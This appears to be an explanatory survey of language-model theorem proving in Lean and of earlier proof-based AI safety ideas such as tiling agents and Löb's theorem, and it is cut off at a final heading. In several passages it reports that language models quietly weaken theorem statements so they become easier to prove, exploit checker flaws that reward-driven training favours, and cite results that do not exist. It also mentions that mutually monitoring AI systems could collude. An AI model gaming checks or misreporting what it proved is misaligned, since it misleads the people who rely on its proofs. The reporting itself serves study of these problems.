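# Language-model theorem proving and proof-based AI safety

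## Formal proof, proof assistants and the early idea of provably safe AI

A formal proof is a mathematical proof whose every step follows from a fixed set of rules, so a computer program can check it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, but the work was slow and expensive. Since 2023, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have learned to write them too, which has made them much cheaper. Some AI safety theorists once hoped that an AI system could improve itself repeatedly and formally prove, before each change, that the new version would still pursue the right goals. Many researchers later gave up on that idea, partly because proofs were too expensive.

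A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. In 1921 David Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into one such system, with a mechanical procedure that would settle whether any given statement follows from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove every true statement or its own consistency. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church then showed that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, traces the part of Hilbert's plan that survived, in which a person or a machine finds a proof, which can be arbitrarily hard, and a small trusted program does the routine work of checking it.

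Users of a proof assistant write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks them step by step. The first proof assistant, Automath, dates from 1967. Rocq (until recently called Coq) followed in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. Most AI systems that search for proofs now use a newer one, Lean.

### A small theorem, line by line

The following Lean theorem, slightly simplified from an example on Lean's website, states that the factorial of any natural number (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to that number) is greater than zero.

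```lean
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0   => 1
  | n+1 => (n + 1) * factorial n

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first three lines define `factorial`, which takes and returns a natural number. For 0 it returns 1, and for n+1 it returns n+1 times the factorial of n.

The next line names the theorem `factorial_pos` and states that, for all n, zero is less than the factorial of n. Everything after `:=` is the proof. `intro n` picks an arbitrary number n. `induction n` splits the proof into two tasks: show that the factorial of 0 is positive, and show that if the factorial of n is positive, so is the factorial of n+1. The symbol `<;>` applies the next command to both tasks, and `grind`, one of Lean's automated commands, finishes them using the definition. A person would argue the same way, using the facts that 1 is positive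 and that the product of two positive numbers is positive.

`grind` builds a detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, the small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects finished proofs. If a bug in `grind` produced an invalid proof, the kernel would reject it. So nobody needs to trust the proof's author, human or machine, although kernels can have bugs of their own. Language models are usable here only because of this check. The 2026 essay describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, comparable to one that had taken its human author several months. The author had to trust the kernel and the theorem statement, but not the agent's reasoning.

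People still have to read the theorem's statement, including the definitions it uses. If someone mistypes the third line as `| n+1 => factorial n`, every factorial becomes 1, but the theorem still holds and the kernel still accepts its proof, which contains no error. The kernel checks the proof against the definition as written, not against the usual meaning of "factorial". Such mistakes aren't always accidental. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove.

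A theorem about a program or machine relies on a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. A proof can be sound even when the specification is poor. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring very large numbers. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was correct, but the formal requirement had left out this kind of attack. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses the case as a warning about AI, where writing the specification looks much harder. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did most of the early work on proof and AI safety.

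### Consistency and soundness

A proof is also only as reliable as the formal system it is written in. A system is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system could prove any statement, including that a faulty program is correct.

Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. The standard example, which relies on Gödel's result, adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. The new axiom is false, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute it, so the enlarged system is consistent even though it proves a false statement.

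Anyone who wants to act on a proof needs the proof system to be sound. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs about one another before choosing a move, and it assumes that the proof system is sound. Without this assumption, finding a proof that the other program will cooperate would not guarantee that it will.

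### Agents that act only on proof

MIRI's researchers wanted to use proof to justify an AI system's decisions about itself. Their idealized agent has a goal, a formal system and a list of possible actions. It searches for a proof that some action achieves the goal, and it acts only when it finds one. Creating a successor (a later AI system that the agent builds, approves or turns itself into) also counts as an action, so it needs a proof too. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls such agents "tiling" when their decision rules approve building similar agents with the same goals, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

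The main reason for requiring proof, when engineers rely on testing for almost everything else, was the number of times an AI might modify itself. Suppose each modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic mistake, such as a corrupted representation of the goal. After a thousand modifications, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 37 percent. After ten thousand, it is about one in 22,000. Better testing lowers the risk per modification, but the risk still compounds.

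Proof is supposed to keep the risk of error from accumulating as an AI repeatedly rewrites itself. In a 2005 comment that MIRI later reprinted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, argued that if a formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky's 2013 post on the tiling paper states the condition more carefully, requiring that the axioms be true (soundness) and not just consistent. The agent then takes the risk of a false axiom once, not again with every rewrite. This works best where true axioms are available. Yudkowsky limited the claim to early self-modification inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment, so it does not cover proofs about the wider world. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thought ethical properties of AI were so hard to prove that designers should instead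 estimate the probability of failure and minimize it.

Proof also appealed because it might let an agent trust a smarter successor without predicting its every action. An agent can't work out what a smarter successor will do in every situation, because then it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched for good ones. `factorial_pos` covers infinitely many numbers without computing a single factorial, and a theorem about a successor could similarly cover all its future actions without listing them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human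 Interests*, added that people already use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

The plan ran into a logical problem almost immediately. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that to approve a successor, the first agent has to not only agree with one particular conclusion but affirm in advance every such judgement the successor might make. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, prevents an agent from doing this in its own system for a successor that reasons with equal strength.

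Even very simple proof-based agents can make bad choices through valid reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes one that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, because it finds a proof of "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the $5. "I take the 10" would then be false, and a false premise implies anything, including getting 0. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and by Löb's theorem that is enough for a proof to exist.

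The researchers mostly said that this work was not a blueprint for a machine, though critics often read it as one. In his post, Yudkowsky called the tiling paper "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and compared it to describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power. Nobody can build that player, but anyone who can't describe it doesn't yet understand chess programs. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model then available of reasoning about a smarter agent. In 2016 Soares, who was in charge of the replies to MIRI's reviewers, wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

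In 2008 Yudkowsky saw no way to hit such a narrow target except by deliberately engineering minds with provably correct self-modifications, and the 2005 comment expressed hope that such rewrites would be manageable. MIRI suggested in 2013 that designers might verify only the top control layer of an advanced system. The early writing did include a hope for literal proofs, at least for the parts of a system that change the rest, but that hope shrank over the following decade.

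### From proof to probability

Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that practical agents would eventually need to reason under logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it hasn't had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the probability axioms require as much confidence in that as in 1 + 1 = 2, even if no one has computed the digit.

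*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a way to handle this. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities day by day as a slow process produces proofs. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 percent is a price of 50 cents. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. Its good properties all follow from this condition, because a trader could exploit any pattern the prices ignored. For example, if the late digits of π look random, shares in "this digit is a 7" end up at about 10 cents.

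One of those properties bears directly on self-trust. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign the sentence a high probability, is roughly as high as that later estimate, even if its present estimate is low. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), presents this as formal backing for the everyday fact that people can have reasonable confidence in their own future reasoning, despite Gödel's results. The property is weaker than the self-trust sought for proof-based agents, because it makes the inductor's future conclusions a better guide than its present ones but doesn't guarantee that they are true. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as inefficient and impractical, with properties that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they set in. The guarantees are therefore little help to an agent deciding whether to launch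 a particular successor today.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's papers, including one on getting a proof assistant to reason about its own proofs. One reviewer expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it's useful, and doubted that the logical obstacle would matter to them. Another thought we probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI we build. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with the second point but only partly with the first, arguing that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work well either. That still seems to me a good reason to be curious about the problem, though it doesn't show that any actual system will run into it.

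Later work on trust between agents mostly took a probabilistic approach. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes how Löb's theorem blocked the proof-based approach, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility instead.

Some researchers continued to work on logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and proposes two that avoid the problem. The most active line of work concerns programs that read each other's source code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. DupocBot defects unless it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Although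 each copy's choice depends on the other's, Löb's theorem, an obstacle elsewhere, here implies that two copies will both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt this theory in Lean and settled an open question about how DupocBot fares against a related program. They also warn that AI systems that monitor one another could use the same kind of transparency to collude.

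Meanwhile, some researchers hoped to use proof in a different way, with people doing the proving. MIRI's 2014 agenda had left out program verification because many others were working on it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) brought it to the centre of AI safety. It argues that researchers should stop accepting AI as an inscrutable black box, extract what a trained system has learned into a form that people can reason about, and prove things about that. This verification is external, so the system itself need not believe or understand the proof.

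Making proofs easier to produce clearly helps people check AI systems from outside, at least when someone can write down what to prove. It is less obvious that it helps an agent decide whether to trust its own successor. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, however easy the proofs are to produce. But an agent with an efficient prover and a small, trustworthy checker might not need to trust its successor's reasoning in general if it can require a proof for each action the successor proposes.

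## How language models find formal proofs

An agent that requires a proof for every proposed action needs a prover that usually finds one quickly. A prover is an AI system that searches for formal proofs. Before mid-2024, the best provers solved fewer than half of a standard set of high-school competition problems. By late 2026, teams of AI agents had formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

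### States, tactics and search

During a proof, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the statements still to prove, called goals, and the facts available for proving them. The user changes the state by typing a tactic, a command such as `intro n` or `induction n`. The proof of `factorial_pos`, the theorem that every factorial is positive, starts with one goal. The symbol ⊢ marks the statement to prove.

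```lean
⊢ ∀ n, 0 < factorial n
```

After `intro n`, the goal concerns one arbitrary number.

```lean
n : Nat
⊢ 0 < factorial n
```

The tactic `induction n` replaces this goal with two.

```lean
⊢ 0 < factorial 0

n : Nat
ih : 0 < factorial n
⊢ 0 < factorial (n + 1)
```

The line labelled `ih` is the induction hypothesis, which the second goal's proof may use. When no goals remain, Lean passes the complete proof to the kernel.

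A prover replaces the person at the keyboard with a language model. The model reads the proof state as text and writes several possible next tactics. Lean tries each one. Some fail, perhaps because they cite a theorem that doesn't exist, and the prover discards them. The rest lead to new proof states, for which the model proposes more tactics. The possible proofs form a tree, and the prover searches it by choosing which branch to extend next. With six proposals at every state, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten tactics, so the prover has to choose its branches well.

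Lean's checks also help to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts and adjusts itself towards those that earned a reward. Lean can supply that reward automatically. Proofs in ordinary prose offer no comparable signal, because a person or a fallible model has to grade them. Automatic checking also works at scale. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) describe a Lean-checking service that has handled millions of requests inside the company Axiom Math, partly to train its models.

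Lean rarely accepts a wrong proof, but its checking isn't perfect. In August 2026, Lean's developers documented a soundness bug in its kernel. Training that rewards acceptance also rewards any trick that gets a bad proof accepted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

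### AlphaProof

The best-documented prover of this step-by-step kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues modelled it on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2025).

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a modern language model. It reads a proof state, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, leaving out all Lean code so that it could not memorize formal proofs of the test problems. It then learned from about 300,000 proof states in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, each paired with the tactic a person had used there.

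The search repeats a cycle. It starts at the original theorem and follows the most promising branch until it reaches a state it hasn't explored. There the network proposes six tactics, and Lean tries them. The search drops the failures and merges tactics that lead to the same state. The network then estimates how many steps remain, and the search uses this number to update its estimates for every state along the branch. To choose a branch, it picks the tactic *a* at each state *s* with the highest score:

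```
Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)
```

Q(s,a) estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It is 1 for a proof one step from the end and about 0.37 for one a hundred steps away. π(a|s) is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. N(s) counts how often the search has tried any tactic at this state, N(s,a) counts how often it has tried this one, and c(s) is a weight that grows slowly. The second part of the score is larger for tactics the search has rarely tried, so the search occasionally returns to them instead of always choosing one that looked best early on.

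The constant τ weakens the effect of the network's probabilities. Hubert and colleagues set it to 200, which makes the probability factor almost equal for all tactics. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimate of how many steps remain.

Unlike a move in a board game, a tactic such as `induction n` can leave several goals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof treats them as separate problems and works first on the one that looks hardest, because proving the easy ones is useless if the hard one can't be proved. It measures a proof's length by its longest branch rather than the total length of all branches, which encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

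AlphaProof needs many different problems to practise on, so a separate language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

For each practice attempt, AlphaProof chose at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof. The network trained only on the steps of finished proofs and disproofs. A scheduler favoured new problems and those the system solved only some of the time, and it gave a problem a larger search budget after each failure. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took roughly another 100,000 TPU-days.

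Training reduced the amount of search the system needed. The final system solved about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, with only 300 search cycles per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

During its search, AlphaProof closes unfinished goals with private placeholder axioms, which would invalidate a final proof if they stayed in it. Before accepting a result, it therefore uses ordinary Lean to check a file containing the whole theorem and proof, then runs another command to confirm that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

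### Training on a single problem

If a longer search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can train on that specific problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. One of Google's Gemini models writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants are used as examples for generating more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original. The network learns tactics that work on the easier versions, and these often help it prove the original.

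The team tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them pure geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The computing times are averages per problem and exclude the main training.

| Method and computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
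| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing AlphaProof's computing time a thousandfold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raised its scores by about 15 percentage points. With 500 TPU-days, it solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements.

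In July 2024 the team tested AlphaProof on that year's Olympiad, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training for each of the three it solved, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

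People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and one of the combinatorics problems took them more than a day. Some problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For these, Gemini suggested 500 answers and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers on one problem and 98 percent on another, but only 7 percent on the hardest. AlphaProof then found the full proofs without human help. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs under the competition's rules and gave each full points.

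Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this much training and that waiting days for a proof is impractical. They also point out that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

### Whole proofs and general-purpose agents

A simpler method is to have a language model write the entire proof at once. Lean checks the proof and, if it fails, reports where and why. The model then uses the errors to revise the proof and tries again. It doesn't get the proof state after every tactic, so one bad line can make an otherwise good proof fail. But it can plan the whole argument in ordinary language before writing any Lean.

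Two models from April 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, took this approach and mixed prose explanations with Lean code. They scored 80.7 and 88.9 percent on miniF2F, the standard set of high-school problems, where the best result before the 2024 Olympiad was 43.4 percent. The miniF2F scores are only roughly comparable because the teams used different versions of the set. On the Putnam problems in AlphaProof's test, the two models scored only 1.6 and 5.3 percent. Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in August 2025 and was trained specifically to correct its own errors.

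Later systems did far better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve. According to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Numina-Lean-Agent combines Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with tools for searching Lean's libraries and compiling proofs, rather than being built around a specialized prover.

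In 2025, a researcher at Galois, a formal verification company, tried Claude Code on Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how the researcher first installed several specialized provers, which didn't help much because they could only prove individual theorems already stated in Lean. Formalizing a theory also requires choosing definitions, breaking large theorems into smaller ones, working out why a proof fails, and sometimes changing a definition as a result. Claude Code could do all of these to some extent.

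The researcher acted as "project manager" for Claude Code and wrote almost no Lean. The agent got about halfway through formalizing an old paper on concurrent programs, in 2,535 lines, though the researcher thought doing it by hand would have been faster. Its most serious mistakes were rare. Sometimes it misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on those comments. Lean reported no error, just as it would report none for the mistyped definition of factorial.

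### Open research problems

By 2026, agents of this general kind could solve some problems that mathematicians had not solved. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, using all 353 that were available as Lean statements in a public collection.

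The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is a Gemini model in a loop. It receives a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the proof. It edits the file, compiles it, reads any errors and continues. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a comment about what it learned, and the next session starts from there.

The full version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Its agents share a pool of partial proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is finished but can't measure how close an unfinished one is, so a cheaper model ranks the partial proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they look. The search then builds mostly on the high-ranked ones.

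One of the problems concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether such sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to every large limit. The full agent proved that they don't, using powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. In one run, AlphaProof proved all but one of the goals it received. The Gemini model split the remaining goal into three smaller statements, which AlphaProof then proved.

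The full agent solved 9 of the 353 problems, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed searches on the other 344 problems. The agent found the proofs on its own, but people had written the Lean statements, and after each success experts checked that the statement matched the original problem.

The researchers then ran the basic version on the same nine problems, and it solved them all. The paper compares costs in detail for six of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two and about twice as expensive on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the general-purpose model, and Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers towards simple loops. The comparison covers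 only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show which version would solve more of the others.

When the agent failed, it had often put the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that was the original problem slightly reworded, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly known results that didn't exist. Neither behavior produced a false success, because Lean does not count a proof as finished while any `sorry` remains.

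### Formalizing very long proofs

A long proof is too much for one agent in one session, so developers divide it into a graph of smaller statements, each linked to those it depends on. In *Turing Agent* (2026), an agent that proposes a division must first prove in Lean that the smaller statements together imply the larger one. Agents start proving the smaller statements, often in parallel, only after this check. The check doesn't establish that the smaller statements are true, since contradictory statements would also pass because they imply anything.

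*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system of the same name in which one agent tries to prove a statement and can mark it as not viable if it turns out to be false. If the statement is too difficult, another agent breaks it into simpler ones. A graph records all this so that later agents can pick up where earlier ones stopped.

The developers used FormaTheoria on the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups that 15 people had taken six years to formalize. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩 2026, *China Science Daily*) reports that between January and August 2026 the system formalized this theorem and three more that build on it, in about 994,000 lines. The system passed doubtful cases to people.

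In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalize the proof, and the work was expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents finished a formalization in 11 days. It has about 13 million lines of Lean (about 10.5 million excluding automatically generated boilerplate) and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

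The agents produced about 6 billion tokens, more than 400 for every line of the finished proof, so most of their output was probably reasoning and failed attempts. Early runs went badly because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by a team that included Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel. The agents used the platform to choose what to prove next and to find theorems that others had already proved.

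People supplied the mathematics. The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof and built on Mathlib. Anthropic notes that the first part follows the plan from Buzzard's project and that 106 files are adapted from earlier formalizations. During the run, Peng gave only occasional instructions, mostly about which theorems to prioritize. The agents worked out the definitions and intermediate steps and wrote the Lean code.

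Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same job. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do. He also told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

An even larger formalization followed on October 26. Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the Lean version at 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days.

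People played a larger role here than in the Fermat project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians gave the agents an initial proof plan and directed them throughout. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

The formalization also uncovered errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team found a problem in a published argument and used a different one. Unlike the Fermat project, this one also produced a new result, in group theory.

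Some of the mathematicians who know Lean best worry about how fast formalization is moving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed large-scale formalization but objected to calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They argued that doing it poorly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Ten days later, on November 4, Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, Axiom describes the 16 million lines as a library that researchers and AI agents can import directly into new proofs.

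## Translating informal statements into formal ones

Autoformalization is machine translation from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem did this on a very large scale. The term covers translating both statements and proofs, but a proof assistant can check only whether a formal proof is correct, not whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original.

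In proof translation, the theorem's statement is already written in Lean, and the model turns an informal proof into a formal one. Lean's kernel rejects every attempt that fails to prove the statement, so the model can safely make many attempts. In statement translation, the model writes the formal statement itself, along with any definitions it needs. Lean checks that the statement is well-formed, but not that it means the same as the original.

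Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, illustrate the gap between informal and formal statements with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. This is a slightly adapted version of their bad translation.

```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The theorem has a sensible name, and Lean accepts an easy proof of it. But `h` assumes that p equals 4, which is not prime, so the theorem is true but applies to no primes. A faithful translation would assume `2 < p` instead.

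### How a statement goes wrong

Kevin Buzzard's Xena post on Lean-checked proofs gives an example that is harder to spot. With small changes, it reads:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include 0. The statement is false because both sides equal 0 when a, b and c are 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles it, because Lean allows false statements to be defined. A correct version would add the assumptions `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`.

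People would notice Buzzard's mistake fairly soon, because nobody can prove a false statement. The mistake in the prime example is worse because it makes the theorem too easy to prove, so a successful proof hides it.

Sometimes the informal text doesn't determine what the formal statement should be. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) shows that an integral sign can mean a Riemann integral, a Lebesgue integral, an integral over a set, a function of its upper limit, or the relation between a function and its antiderivative. Mathematicians pick the right meaning from context without noticing, but a translator has to choose one explicitly.

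Other errors have mundane causes. In January 2026 a participant on Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's chat forum, noticed that a formal lemma didn't match the written plan it came from. The mathematician Terence Tao traced the problem to an autocomplete tool, which had also formalized one of the formulas that an author had commented out of the source file.

### Why AlphaProof could use bad translations

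Mistranslations matter much less when the formal statements are used only for practice. AlphaProof was trained on 80 million of them, roughly 80 for each informal problem, and its training did not require identifying the faithful translations.

In the training settings that Hubert and colleagues published, the scheduler gave a weight of 1 to statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those it had thoroughly proved, and 0 to those it had disproved. The false Fermat statement would therefore have dropped out once AlphaProof found the counterexample, and the theorem about primes equal to 4 would have almost disappeared once AlphaProof could prove it reliably. Each would have used some computing time and perhaps taught the network a little.

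That tolerance disappears when someone wants the answer to a particular question, as at the 2024 Olympiad, where people did the translating.

### The OpenAI theorem release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the first thing to check about any of them is whether the theorem in the code is the same as the one in the paper.

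In about 38 of the 290 papers, or 13 percent, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, though not the headline one. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. Nobody had yet systematically checked many of the other papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures there.

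The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) take a much harsher view in *The Industrialization of Noise*, calling the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979 they had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticizing it and building on it. Because human attention is limited, DeMillo and Lipton think hundreds of unread manuscripts will overwhelm this process. One of their three main objections to automated proof concerns specification, the question of what exactly someone has proved.

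I think they are right that attention is the bottleneck, but Lean reduces how much of it a result needs. A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof and read the statement, which is often short.

A formal statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines of Lean from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families in the classification. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

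Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the agents had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. This argument doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose. If one entry on the list matched every finite group, the theorem would be trivial.

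A conjecture without a proof lacks even this evidence. In November 2026, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib didn't have the necessary definitions.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

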